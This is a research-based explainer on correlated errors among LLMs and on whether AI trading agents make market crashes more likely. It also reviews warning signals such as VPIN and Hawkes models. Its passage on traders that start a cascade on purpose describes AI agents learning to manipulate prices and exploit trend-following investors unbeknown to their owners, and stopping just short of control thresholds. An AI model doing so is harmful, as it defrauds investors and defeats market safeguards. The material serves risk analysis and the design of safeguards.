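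In one model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives every customer the same list. If both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the second name on the list. If it had ranked the candidates itself, it would often have hired its own first choice. Under fairly mild conditions, the first choice in an independent ranking is better on average than the second choice in an equally accurate shared one, so a slightly more accurate shared list does not make up for the loss of an independent ranking.

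Each firm may use the algorithm anyway, because part of the harm falls on its competitor, which has to choose from what is left. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, for some levels of accuracy, each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither used it. They don't claim that this is common, and an algorithm that is nearly always right is worth sharing. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss in its own model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk overall. In finance, too, several decision-makers want the same limited thing. Funds that follow the same formula bid against one another when they buy and compete for the same few buyers when they sell, as in August 2007.

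*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 LLMs, mostly on multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one public leaderboard of 349 models, against 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two.

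Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Some of the apparent shared errors among accurate models may also come from mistakes in the answer key. If the official answer is wrong, good models will tend to agree on the right one and be marked as sharing a mistake. This could explain part of the trend but hardly all of it, because agreement was also widespread among weaker models.

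A formula from survey statistics translates such correlations into a number of independent opinions. If *n* forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, the average of their forecasts is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent forecasters. When *r* is 0 this gives *n*, and when *r* is 1 it gives 1. As *n* grows, the result approaches 1/*r*, so with *r* at 0.5 even a million forecasters are worth no more than two.

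*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten LLM forecasters were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. That implies a correlation (*r*) of about 0.68, close to the 0.70 measured between agents running the same small model. Groups of 5 to 40 agents chose the right one of two answers 66% to 70% of the time, no better than a single agent's 70%. Mixing models from four families lowered the correlation to 0.40, which makes ten forecasters equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Asking agents to play different roles, such as sceptic or specialist, brought a similar gain.

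Much of the similarity seems to come from *preference optimization*, a late stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the same model before and after this stage. In a version with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.75, while accuracy rose from 68% to 78%. A firm choosing a model for itself would reasonably take the more accurate version, even though it makes the whole population more alike. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe the same conflict between private and common interest. The exact figures may not hold for larger models or more open-ended tasks, and the questions were designed to catch common misconceptions, which may have made the errors more similar than usual.

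Other tests, using different models, also found correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine LLMs that graded the same material were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about one in twenty. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three LLMs on deciding which side of a bet had won. Their errors had correlations of 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69, which by the same formula makes the three equivalent to about 1.4 independent models. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's Llama was also wrong 77% of the time. A platform that paid out whenever two of the three agreed would get much less protection against errors than the number of suppliers suggests.

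However, correlated errors are only an indirect guide to cascades. Ten programs that correctly sell on true news push the price down as much as ten that sell on false news. Systems can also act alike without sharing a model, through ordinary herding. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* sets out a theory in which agents that defer to their peers multiply one another's errors. If they defer more under stress, the group behaves as though it had a common flaw even when it has none. The paper's numbers are illustrative.

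Sharing a model can change the reproduction number drastically. In the earlier case, *k* was 10 and *p* was 0.05, so R was 0.5 and cascades averaged two reactions. Suppose that *p* is 0.05 because all the systems run on one model, and 5% of false headlines fool that model. Nobody reacts to the other 95%. When a headline does fool the model, all ten readers react, and so does every system that reads their output, provided that output repeats the error. R is therefore 0 for most false headlines and 10 for the rest, and 0.5 is only the average. Using models from different suppliers does not guarantee protection, since the three LLMs that sold everything on the fake Emulex release came from three different companies.

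## Do AI agents make trading cascades more likely?

An agent that sells in response to a false story can move a price only if someone has given it money and permission to trade. Large financial firms have mostly not given agents that permission so far, but some private investors have.

### Who lets an agent trade?

The best figures on firms' use of agents come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 196 firms that took part, 105 answered the detailed questions about agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of the 105 used agents to support decisions. Some 46% had agents that could act within preset rules, and 22% had agents that needed a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that could start and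 complete actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, or planned to within a year.

The firms reported on themselves, and Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that the results describe the participants, not the whole sector. Press reports are consistent with the results, however. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in Chinese by 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). These firms have long traded by algorithm, so the restriction presumably applies to newer systems that make their own judgements.

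Having a person approve each trade slows a cascade, but AI agents at different firms may still give much the same advice. The three largest suppliers of access to AI models account for 54% of the supplier relationships that firms reported, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). If agents at several firms recommend the same sale on the same morning, the people reviewing those trades may approve them all. The published figures don't show how often that happens.

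Retail investors have gone further, with agents running more than 150,000 accounts at Robinhood. That number doesn't measure how much money the accounts hold, how often they trade or how many own the same shares. But with so many accounts, it is reasonable to ask what would happen if a few hundred agents owned the same stock and read the same false headline. Wang and Saxena tried to answer that question.

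### How three models traded one position

Wang and Saxena first reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents. In these designs an LLM makes each trading decision, and the agent can't decide again until it has finished a round of reasoning. For their experiment, they kept those two features and dropped nearly everything else.

The researchers tested OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash (Luna, DeepSeek and Gemini from here on). Each model had to manage 300 shares of Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon Mobil and reply with a single order to buy, sell or hold. Each prompt gave recent prices, which had changed by between −6% and +6% over five minutes, and stated whether the model had just bought the shares or was holding them at a 3% loss. Half the prompts also included an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.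 Combining nine price changes, two positions, three stocks and the presence or absence of the headline gave 108 situations, and each model answered each one three times.

DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the headline, and Luna sold in 77% of cases. When they sold, they nearly always sold all 300 shares. DeepSeek and Luna behaved much the same when the story was about a resignation or a poor profit forecast instead, and when a longer prompt had analysts summarise the situation and a risk manager urge caution.

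Without a headline, the models behaved quite differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% and it was already losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired the shares, but sometimes sold if it was losing money. So all three could start a crash by reacting to news, but only DeepSeek and, less often, Gemini would make one worse by reacting to prices.

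The models also received four real hoaxes. All three sold everything on the Emulex press release. DeepSeek sold in 99% of its decisions on both the 2013 Associated Press tweet and the 2023 report of an explosion at the Pentagon, while Gemini sold in 96% on the tweet and 90% on the explosion report. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on these two hoaxes, usually with the explanation that the report needed confirmation. The fourth hoax was a 2022 tweet from an account impersonating the drug company Eli Lilly. Gemini sold on it in 97% of decisions, DeepSeek in 25% and Luna in none.

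One weakness of these replays is that the models may have read about the hoaxes in training. To check for this, Wang and Saxena varied how the Associated Press tweet referred to Barack Obama. The original tweet named him, but their main test used "the President" instead. When they restored the name, Gemini's selling fell from 96% of decisions to 28%, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. Gemini had recognised a famous case, which would not help it with a new hoax.

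### From 200 decisions to a crash

To find out what such decisions would do to a price, Wang and Saxena built a simulated market for one share worth $100. Every second, the price moved according to

change in price = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

where λ is the effect of a single share on the price. It started at $0.0004 and could rise to five times that as prices became more volatile, because real liquidity thins out in a crash. "Value traders" pulled the price back towards $100 by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar it had fallen below that level.

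These numbers can be used to estimate the effect of any steady sale. The price stops falling when value traders are buying as fast as others are selling, so the fall in dollars is about the number of shares sold per second divided by 80. One program in the simulation sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, which should lower the price by $2.50. The measured fall was 2.6%. A larger program, modelled on the 2010 program, sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, which should lower the price by about $9.17. The measured fall was 9.2%.

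Wang and Saxena then added agents that each owned 300 shares and traded with the probabilities measured earlier. Each agent decided every 240 seconds, at staggered times. That was the delay they had measured for TradingAgents, a popular open-source design. The false SEC headline reached about 93% of the agents. They counted any fall of 5% or more as a flash crash. With DeepSeek agents, a flash crash occurred in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150, and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run had a flash crash, regardless of the model used.

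Two hundred agents should not be enough to cause a crash by steady selling alone. If 93% of them sell 300 shares each within four minutes, they sell about 233 shares a second, and the same division gives a fall of only $2.92. The rest of the fall must come from the way the orders arrive. Each agent sells all its shares in one order, several orders may land within a few seconds, and the resulting price jumps thin the market just as the next orders come in. The paper's variations on the simulation support this. With 200 agents, no run crashed if λ stayed constant. If each agent split its sale into two orders, only 13% to 17% of runs crashed, and with four orders none did. With 400 agents, steady selling alone gives a fall of $5.83, so splitting the orders could not prevent a crash, and it did not do so in the simulation.

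A crash of this kind is mostly a common-cause failure. Luna's agents ignored prices, so they could not react to one another's sales. They still crashed the market almost as often as DeepSeek's agents did, because they had all read the same headline.

The agents produced a true cascade when a selling program, rather than a headline, lowered the price. The smaller selling program lowered it by 2.6% on its own. With 300 DeepSeek agents in the market, it caused a flash crash in 94% of runs, because some agents saw their losses and sold, which increased the losses of the others. The larger program lowered the price by 9.2% on its own. Adding 200 DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 13.8%. Doubling their number took it to 17.3%, and with 800 of them the price fell by 23.7%. With 800 Gemini agents it grew only to 11.6%, because many of them bought as the price fell. Luna agents had no effect on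 the size of the fall.

Faster agents did worse in the simulation. When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every 60 seconds, the larger program's price fall reached 35.9%, because the agents had several chances to sell before the value traders had time to restore the price.

### What stopped the simulated crashes

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that none of the 15 designs fully describes. A *fast path* froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, without consulting the LLM. *Hard limits* capped each agent at 300 shares and stopped it from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position. *Corroboration* prevented an agent from acting on a headline until a second source confirmed it. The table gives the average deepest price fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

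| | False headline | Smaller selling program | Larger selling program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast path | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Checking for a second source worked perfectly on the simulated headline because it had none. Outside simulations, false stories sometimes gain a second source, as the tariff report of April 2025 did within minutes. When the check failed for half of the 400 agents, 88% of runs ended in a crash. Checking only the sender would probably have missed all four hoaxes, since they arrived through a hacked news account, a press-release service and accounts with verification badges.

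The fast path did best overall, but it was extremely sensitive. It acted when the price fell within a minute by three times the usual variation, or roughly 0.2% in this low-noise market. Real shares often move that much for no particular reason. Even in the simulation, it stopped Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times per calm hour because their own trading set it off. Raising the threshold to five times the usual variation cut false alarms to 1.5 an hour and still prevented nearly all of the damage.

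The effect of a loss limit depends heavily on what the agent does when it reaches it. The hard limits made a losing agent stop trading and keep its shares, whereas a stop-loss order, the usual protection for a private investor, sells them. When the researchers replaced the limit with a stop-loss at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 simulated shocks. The first agents to sell pushed others past their thresholds, and those sales pushed still more agents past theirs. Portfolio insurers set off the same kind of chain in 1987, but with a slow human step between the formula and the order. The fast path did not help, because stop-loss orders bypassed it. The size of the collapse is partly due to the model. Its 400 agents own 120,000 shares, and at the starting value of λ, selling them all at once lowers the price by $48, however cheap the shares have become. In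 a real market, bargain hunters would probably start buying sooner.

American exchanges have their own pause for single stocks, called Limit Up-Limit Down, which regulators introduced after the crash of 2010. For large companies, it prevents trades more than 5% away from the average price of the previous five minutes, and it pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. In 300 simulated runs with the false headline and 200 or 400 agents, it never paused trading. The agents' sales arrived over about four minutes, and the average fell along with the price. If a share slides steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the five-minute average ends at $96.80. The lower limit is then $91.96, so the price has dropped 8% without reaching it. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell by 8.2% on average.

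With the larger selling program, the pause did start about twice in each run, and it limited the fall to 12.9% instead of 17.3%. So the pause reduces the damage from sudden falls but can miss slower ones.

### How far to trust the simulation

The paper is a preprint, and its market is small. Selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%, which is realistic for a thinly traded stock but much too large a drop for Microsoft, one of the three companies in the probe. Wang and Saxena found that the number of agents needed for a crash grew in proportion to the market's depth. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents were enough, only 1% of the agent accounts that Robinhood reported. They tested markets up to ten times as deep. If the same proportion held at a hundred times, a crash would take about 30,000 agents, a fifth of those accounts, all holding the same stock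 and using models that react alike. That is possible, but nobody has shown that any real company's shareholders fit this description.

The result also depends heavily on timing. The main experiment gave every agent the same 240-second cycle. When the researchers gave each agent its own cycle of between 60 and 600 seconds, only 13% of runs with 400 agents crashed after the headline, but 97% of runs with 600 agents did. This version is more realistic because real agents run on different hardware and schedules.

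Some of the other figures rest on only nine answers per situation, counting all three stocks. When the researchers resampled those answers to see how much chance mattered, the share of runs in which 300 DeepSeek agents turned the smaller selling program into a crash varied from 40% to 100%. The result for the headline is much steadier. In 15 runs, Luna made each agent's decisions live in the minutes after the headline instead of reusing its earlier answers, and the market crashed as often as before.

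Varying the agents did not reliably prevent crashes. With 200 agents drawn from all three models, the market crashed after the headline in 92% of runs. Giving the agents five different investor personalities cut the crash rate to 4% for DeepSeek, because the long-term savers and value investors did not sell, but with 400 agents the market still crashed in every run. Luna agents had never traded on prices alone, but when one in five was given the momentum trader personality, 400 Luna agents turned the smaller selling program into a crash in every run.

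The experiment compares a market with LLM agents to one without them, not to one in which the same investors read the same headline and trade for themselves. The Emulex crash suggests that people can make the same mistake. The simulation therefore shows that LLM agents can crash a thin market, but not that they would do so more often than the customers they replace.

### Experiments in which the agents disagreed

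Other researchers have found AI traders less prone to follow a crowd. In *Ex Machina* (2026), published by the European Central Bank, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues studied withdrawals from a mutual fund. Investors who leave a troubled fund early can get a better price than those who wait, so it may pay to leave just because others are, as in a bank run. According to Mint, the researchers put two kinds of AI investor in this position.

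The first kind used *Q-learning*, a method in which a program learns from trial and reward. In its simplest form, the program keeps an estimate of what each action is worth and updates it after every attempt:

new estimate = old estimate + a × (reward − old estimate)

where *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly it learns. These investors tended to act in unison. Either nearly all stayed or nearly all withdrew, and they leaned towards withdrawing even when the fund's condition did not justify it.

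The pessimism might arise because trial-and-error learners generally stop learning about an option once they stop choosing it. As an invented example, suppose staying earns 5 if the others stay and loses 20 if they run, while leaving earns nothing. With *a* at 0.5, an investor that values staying at 5 and then gets caught in one run lowers its estimate to 5 + 0.5 × (−20 − 5) = −7.5. Leaving now looks better, so it leaves, and it won't discover that staying has become profitable again unless it happens to experiment. The recommender that stopped showing a post after ten unlucky views made the same kind of mistake. The pessimism in *Ex Machina* may have other causes.

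The second kind of investor, an LLM, analyzed the situation much as a textbook investor would and did not withdraw without good reason. But the LLM investors differed in their predictions of what the others would do, so some withdrew and others stayed. That makes a full run less likely, but it also makes the amount withdrawn harder to predict, so it is harder for a fund to judge how much cash to keep.

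In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding, using LLMs in place of human traders. The traders act in turn, and each receives a private hint about an asset's value and sees what earlier traders did. A trader who ignores the hint and copies the others is herding. The LLMs relied mostly on their own hints and herded less than human participants had. However, explicit instructions to maximise profit could induce them to herd in situations where herding was profitable.

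According to Wang and Saxena's summary, LLM traders in Ross and co-authors' simulated market mispriced the asset together when they had read the same misleading commentary, and more capable models acted more alike. This result fits Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models make more similar errors. The result also suggests that better models won't necessarily make a market of agents more diverse.

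### Traders that start a cascade on purpose

In all these experiments the agents do damage by accident. Winston Dou and Itay Goldstein, finance professors at the Wharton School, consider AI traders that could profit from causing it. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) introduces their research on well-informed AI speculators that plan ahead and could coordinate to manipulate *positive-feedback investors*, people or programs that buy after a price has risen and sell after it has fallen. 凤凰网 describes a Wharton simulation in which trading programs gradually came to manipulate prices by responding to one another's trades, without ever communicating.

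In 1990, the economist J. Bradford De Long and his co-authors described a version of this strategy for human speculators. Suppose a share is worth $100 and every 10,000 shares bought or sold move its price by a dollar. A speculator who buys 10,000 shares pushes the price to $101 and pays $100.50 on average. If nobody reacts, selling the shares pushes the price back to $100, so the speculator also sells at an average of $100.50 and makes nothing. But if trend followers see the rise and buy until the price reaches $104, the speculator can sell at an average of $103.50 and make $30,000. The trend followers are left with shares that cost them more than $100. The speculator can also do the reverse, selling first to set off other sales and then buying at the lower price.

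An accidental cascade needs a trigger that happens to be large enough, whereas an exploiter can try a small trigger, watch how the others respond and adjust the next one. Accidents also tend to cost the participants money, which gives them a reason to fix their programs, as the booksellers presumably did when they noticed their prices. An exploiter gains from the feedback, so it has a reason to keep it going. It may also be able to learn where a control such as the fast path takes effect and stop just short of it, so a threshold that works against accidents may fail against an exploiter.

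Intent is also harder to prove. Sarao's cancelled orders helped prosecutors show that he meant to deceive. But if a program has learned through trial and reward to move prices, its owner may never have asked for manipulation or known about it.

Both kinds of failure can occur in the same market. DeepSeek's agents sold when prices fell and they were losing money, which made them the type of positive-feedback investors that such a speculator could exploit. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, someone who bet against the stock before planting the false headline would have profited from the crash without hacking any agents.

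### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from whether the agents had the same information. In Hansen and Lee's experiments, each trader had its own hint, so a trader who trusted its own information acted independently of the rest. In the headline experiment, all the agents had the same information, and trusting it made them sell together. One model, Luna, ignored price movements, which is roughly what Hansen and Lee would call not herding, but its agents still crashed the market. Ross and co-authors also gave their traders a shared text and found shared mistakes.

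The LLMs in *Ex Machina* disagreed about whether to leave a fund, a decision that depends on what other investors will do. LLMs can reason to different conclusions about that. A report of accounting fraud is bad news for a shareholder whatever other investors think, so there is much less to disagree about. The Q-learning investors had no text to interpret. They learned from the results of one another's choices, so they could settle into a common habit in a way that separately prompted LLMs can't.

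Timing and order size matter too. In the laboratory experiments, traders act one at a time, and the price adjusts before the next one decides. In the simulated market, a trader may take four minutes to decide, and the price may have moved by the time it sells all its shares in one order. Even with identical opinions, agents that sold in small pieces or on different schedules did far less damage, up to a certain number of agents.

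The instructions may be the easiest of these choices to overlook, because they can change even when the model stays the same. A sentence about momentum in the instructions made some of Luna's agents amplify a fall they would otherwise have ignored, and an instruction to maximise profit made Hansen and Lee's LLMs herd. A regulator who knew only which models investors were using could not predict whether their agents would make cascades more or less likely.

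## Which warning signs have been tried in markets, and do they work?

The fast path in Wang and Saxena's simulation only had to detect that a price was already falling. Most warning signs proposed for real markets are meant to do something harder, though their purposes differ. At two o'clock on 6 May 2010, a good measure of fragility would have shown that buyers were scarce and that a large sale could do unusual damage. A prediction would have had to indicate that prices would collapse that afternoon. A detector of crashes under way would not have needed to give a signal until 2:42, but that would have left only about three minutes to act. A measure that does one of these jobs well may be useless for the others.

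### How often would an alarm be right?

Crashes are rare, so even a good alarm is usually wrong. Suppose that one trading day in 1,000 brings a crash, and that an alarm goes off on 90% of crash days and 5% of other days. In 100,000 days there are 100 crash days, and the alarm catches 90 of them. It also goes off on 4,995 of the 99,900 quiet days. Only 90 of its 5,085 alarms, or about 1.8%, are correct. In general,

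share of alarms that are correct = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

where *p* is the share of days with a crash, *d* is the share of crash days that the alarm catches, and *f* is the share of quiet days on which it goes off by mistake.

Catching every crash would raise the share of correct alarms to only 2.0%, because nearly all the alarms come from quiet days. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate *f* would have to drop from 5% to 0.09%, or about one false alarm in four years of trading.

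An alarm that is right 1.8% of the time can still be useful, because it raises the estimated chance of a crash eighteenfold. An exchange might reasonably call in extra staff when it goes off, but closing would be foolish. A response is worth its cost if the damage it prevents in a real crash is more than about 57 times that cost.

If two independent alarms of this quality went off together, they would be right 24% of the time. Market indicators are seldom independent, though, because most rise when trading becomes fast and volatile. They are also hard to test. If one trading day in 1,000 is a crash day, four years of data contain about one crash, and an alarm that catches only half of all crashes has an even chance of catching it.

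### One-sided trading

A market maker who keeps buying from people who know that the price is about to fall will lose money. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, call such order flow toxic, and argue that it helped to drive many market makers away on 6 May 2010. An older measure, PIN, estimates the share of orders that come from better-informed traders:

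PIN = αμ / (αμ + 2ε)

Here α is the probability that a trading period brings news, μ is the rate at which informed traders send orders in periods with news, and ε is the rate at which uninformed buyers send orders. The model uses the same rate ε for uninformed sellers. If 40% of periods bring news, informed traders send 50 orders an hour in those periods, and uninformed buyers and sellers each send 40 an hour, PIN is 20 / (20 + 80), or 20%. Nobody can observe these rates directly, and estimating them is difficult in a market as busy as the E-mini.

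Easley and colleagues therefore proposed VPIN, the "volume-synchronized probability of informed trading", which needs only prices and volumes. It divides trading into buckets of equal volume, for example 40,000 E-mini contracts, or about a fiftieth of an average day's trading. For each bucket, it estimates how many contracts changed hands because a buyer was in a hurry and how many because a seller was. Then

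VPIN = average over the last 50 buckets of |buys − sells| / 40,000

A bucket with 26,000 contracts of hurried buying and 14,000 of hurried selling has an imbalance of 0.3. The measure updates more often when trading is heavy because buckets fill faster.

Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN rose for hours before the crash and reached a record by 2:30 p.m., two minutes before the large sale began. They suggested that market makers could use it to manage risk and that regulators could use it to slow or halt trading before a crash. They had applied for a patent on VPIN and disclosed a financial interest in it, which made independent tests especially important.

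In *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2011, revised 2013), Andersen and Bondarenko recalculated VPIN from E-mini trades between January 2008 and July 2010. They confirmed that it climbed on the day of the crash, 6 May 2010, from below 0.40 in early trading to about 0.53 just before the crash, but it reached its record high only after the crash was over. An alarm set at 0.53 would have gone off that day, but also on 26 earlier days, about once a month on average, none of which had this kind of crash. Some of those days fell in the financial crisis of 2008, when a warning of ordinary turbulence might have been useful.

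VPIN is also too slow to follow a crash as it happens. It is an average over 50 buckets, so one new bucket can change it by at most 0.02. The 55,000 contracts that traded in the last 14 seconds before the pause would fill fewer than one and a half buckets, so they could have raised VPIN by no more than 0.03.

The more serious objection is to how VPIN classifies trades as buys or sells. The original version labelled all the trades in each minute as buys if the price had risen and as sells if it had fallen. Andersen and Bondarenko give an example with a bucket of 1,000 contracts. When the trades take six minutes, 500 contracts count as buys and 500 as sells, so the imbalance is zero. When the same trades happen six times as fast, they all occur within one minute and get the same label, so the imbalance is 1. At speeds in between, it is 0.4, 0, 0.6 and 0.8. Even if each minute's label were chosen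 by coin toss, the expected imbalance would be about 0.25 when a bucket spans ten minutes of equal volume and 0.5 when it spans two.

VPIN tends to rise whenever trading speeds up, whether or not the trading is one-sided. When Andersen and Bondarenko labelled trades as buys or sells in blocks of equal volume instead of minute by minute, VPIN's link with trading volume almost disappeared, and VPIN tended to fall when prices became more volatile.

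They also compared how well several measures forecast the size of price moves. One benchmark used only the number of minutes in each bucket, ignoring whether prices rose or fell. Another was the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the next month. The table shows how much of the variation in the size of price moves each measure explained by itself.

| Measure | Next bucket | Next 50 buckets (about a day) |
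|---|---|---|
| Original VPIN | 2% | 8% |
| Number of minutes per bucket | 8% | 27% |
| Newer VPIN | 11% | 39% |
| Trading volume | 9% | 34% |
| VIX | 21% | 78% |

The original VPIN did worse than the benchmark that ignored price direction. The newer version, which Easley and colleagues introduced in 2012, splits each minute's volume into buys and sells according to the size of the price change. It counts 84% of the volume as buys if the price rises by one standard deviation, and half if the price doesn't change. A big price move automatically produces a big imbalance, so VPIN is partly a measure of volatility. That helps it forecast volatility, because volatile periods tend to last, but the VIX was about twice as good at this.

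VPIN's inventors replied, in a paper also called *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara, 2012), that their critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate" and conclusions they had never drawn. The published reply (2014) adds that independent research refutes the criticism. The complaint about methodology doesn't fit the critics' 2013 revision well, because that revision also tests the newer version of VPIN. It found that the newer VPIN had exceeded its 6 May level on 49 earlier days. In *Assessing Measures of Toxic Order Flow and Early Warning Signals for Market Turbulence* (Andersen and Bondarenko, 2015), the critics used more detailed records to identify buys and sells. They found that the newer VPIN labels these less accurately than a standard rule applied to individual trades, and concluded that VPIN forecasts volatility only because volatility causes labelling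 errors.

The evidence favours Andersen and Bondarenko's view that VPIN adds little to simpler measures. But the VIX would not have singled out the day of the crash either, because although it jumped on 6 May, it stayed well below its levels in 2008 and 2009. It is much easier to forecast that prices will move a lot than that they will collapse and recover within half an hour.

### Slower recovery before a tipping point

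A different idea comes from research on ecosystems and climate. As a system approaches a tipping point, it may take longer to recover from small disturbances, a pattern called *critical slowing down*. A ball in a steep bowl soon settles after a push, but it rolls about for longer if the bowl is nearly flat. In a simple model, the distance *x* from the usual state changes according to

x(t+1) = a × x(t) + noise

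where *a* is the share of a disturbance that remains one step later. If *a* is 0.5, half of it is gone after one step. If *a* is 0.9, that takes between six and seven steps.

Slow recovery makes *x* more variable, because old disturbances are still present when new ones arrive. If the noise has variance *s*² and each shock is independent of earlier ones, the variance *v* of *x* settles where v = a²v + s², which gives

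v = s² / (1 − a²)

With *s*² equal to 1, the variance rises from 1.33 to 5.26 as *a* goes from 0.5 to 0.9. But larger shocks can also raise the variance to 5.26 without any slowing, if *a* stays at 0.5 and *s*² rises from 1 to about 3.95. To tell the two causes apart, researchers measure the correlation between each value and the one before. This correlation equals *a*, so it rises if recovery slows but not if shocks get bigger.

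In *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical Transitions* (2016), Guttal, Raghavendra and colleagues tested the Dow Jones index for critical slowing down before the crashes of 1929, 1987, 2000 and 2008. For each crash, they took the 1,000 trading days up to the market's peak, removed the long-term trend, and calculated the variance and correlation over a moving window of 500 days. The variance rose strongly before all four crashes, but the correlation rose weakly or not at all. The S&P 500, the Nasdaq index and the main German and British indices also showed no slowing down before the crashes tested. Guttal and colleagues infer that growing shocks caused the crashes while the markets were still far from a tipping point.

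Rising variance could itself be a warning. In 115 years of Dow data, Guttal and colleagues found 16 periods in which it rose very steadily. Nine came before or near the start of a crisis, including some lesser ones such as the oil shock of 1973, and seven were false alarms. This success rate is far higher than 1.8% partly because the task was much easier. A signal that lasted from June 1926 to May 1927 counts as a warning of the October 1929 crash, but an investor who sold in response would have missed a large rise. Guttal and colleagues acknowledge that the signals don't show when a crash will come.

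The choice of measure also matters. Volatility, which is based on daily percentage changes rather than distance from a trend, did not rise consistently before every crash. For example, it did not do so in the Dow before the 2000 crash.

Markets can also crash without reliable warning when traders imitate each other. Guttal and colleagues simulated a market in which optimists become pessimists more often when there are many pessimists, and vice versa. Prices sometimes crashed abruptly, but over 5,000 runs neither variance nor correlation showed a consistent trend beforehand. In this respect, the model resembles cascades among trading programs more closely than a slow approach to a tipping point does.

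Whether markets have tipping points is still disputed. *Flickering in Information Spreading Precedes Critical Transitions in Financial Markets* argues that they do, and looks for warnings in unstable networks of connections between parts of the market. Guttal and colleagues themselves mention a study that reported slowing down in housing-market data before 2008. Slowing in one part of the market might not show up in an index, though their preliminary check of the Dow's 30 companies found no consistent pattern of it. In any case, a 500-day window is of little use for detecting a failure that develops in an afternoon.

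### Price changes that trigger price changes

Self-excitation models come closest to measuring a cascade directly, because they estimate the reproduction number from the timing of events. In a *Hawkes model*, which seismologists also use for earthquakes and their aftershocks, each event temporarily makes further events more likely:

rate at time t = μ + Σ nβe^(−β(t − tᵢ))

The constant μ is the rate of events with outside causes, such as reactions to news. The sum covers all earlier events, which occurred at times *t*ᵢ. Each one raises the rate by *nβ*, and this effect fades at a speed set by β. An event directly causes *n* others on average, so *n* is the reproduction number. When *n* is below 1, it is also the share of all events that earlier ones triggered.

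In *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, Filimonov and Sornette (2012) fitted the model to more than 24 million changes in the E-mini's price from 1998 to August 2010. They measured the price as the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell, and estimated *n* in windows of 10, 20 and 30 minutes. The estimate was about 0.3 until mid-2000, rose to 0.6 by 2002, and stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They attribute the rise to algorithmic trading, which grew over the same years. Busier trading alone can't explain it, because the estimates were much lower when they assigned random times to each day's price changes.

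On 6 May 2010, *n*, the average number of further price changes that each price change directly triggers, rose from an average of 0.72 to 0.95. This increases the average cascade from about 3.6 price changes to 20, counting the outside event that starts it. On 27 April, when a downgrade of Greek debt caused a fall that Filimonov and Sornette consider comparable, *n* stayed within its normal range. Distinguishing these two days is a strength of the method, because they looked similar in prices and volumes alone.

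The evidence that *n* gave a warning is weaker. By 2:30 p.m. on 6 May it had risen above the level that marks the top 5% of readings. If that level describes ordinary trading, about one ordinary reading in 20 also exceeds it. With a new reading every five minutes, that is about four a day, though they would tend to come in clusters. The rate of false alarms can't be estimated from two days that were chosen because prices fell sharply.

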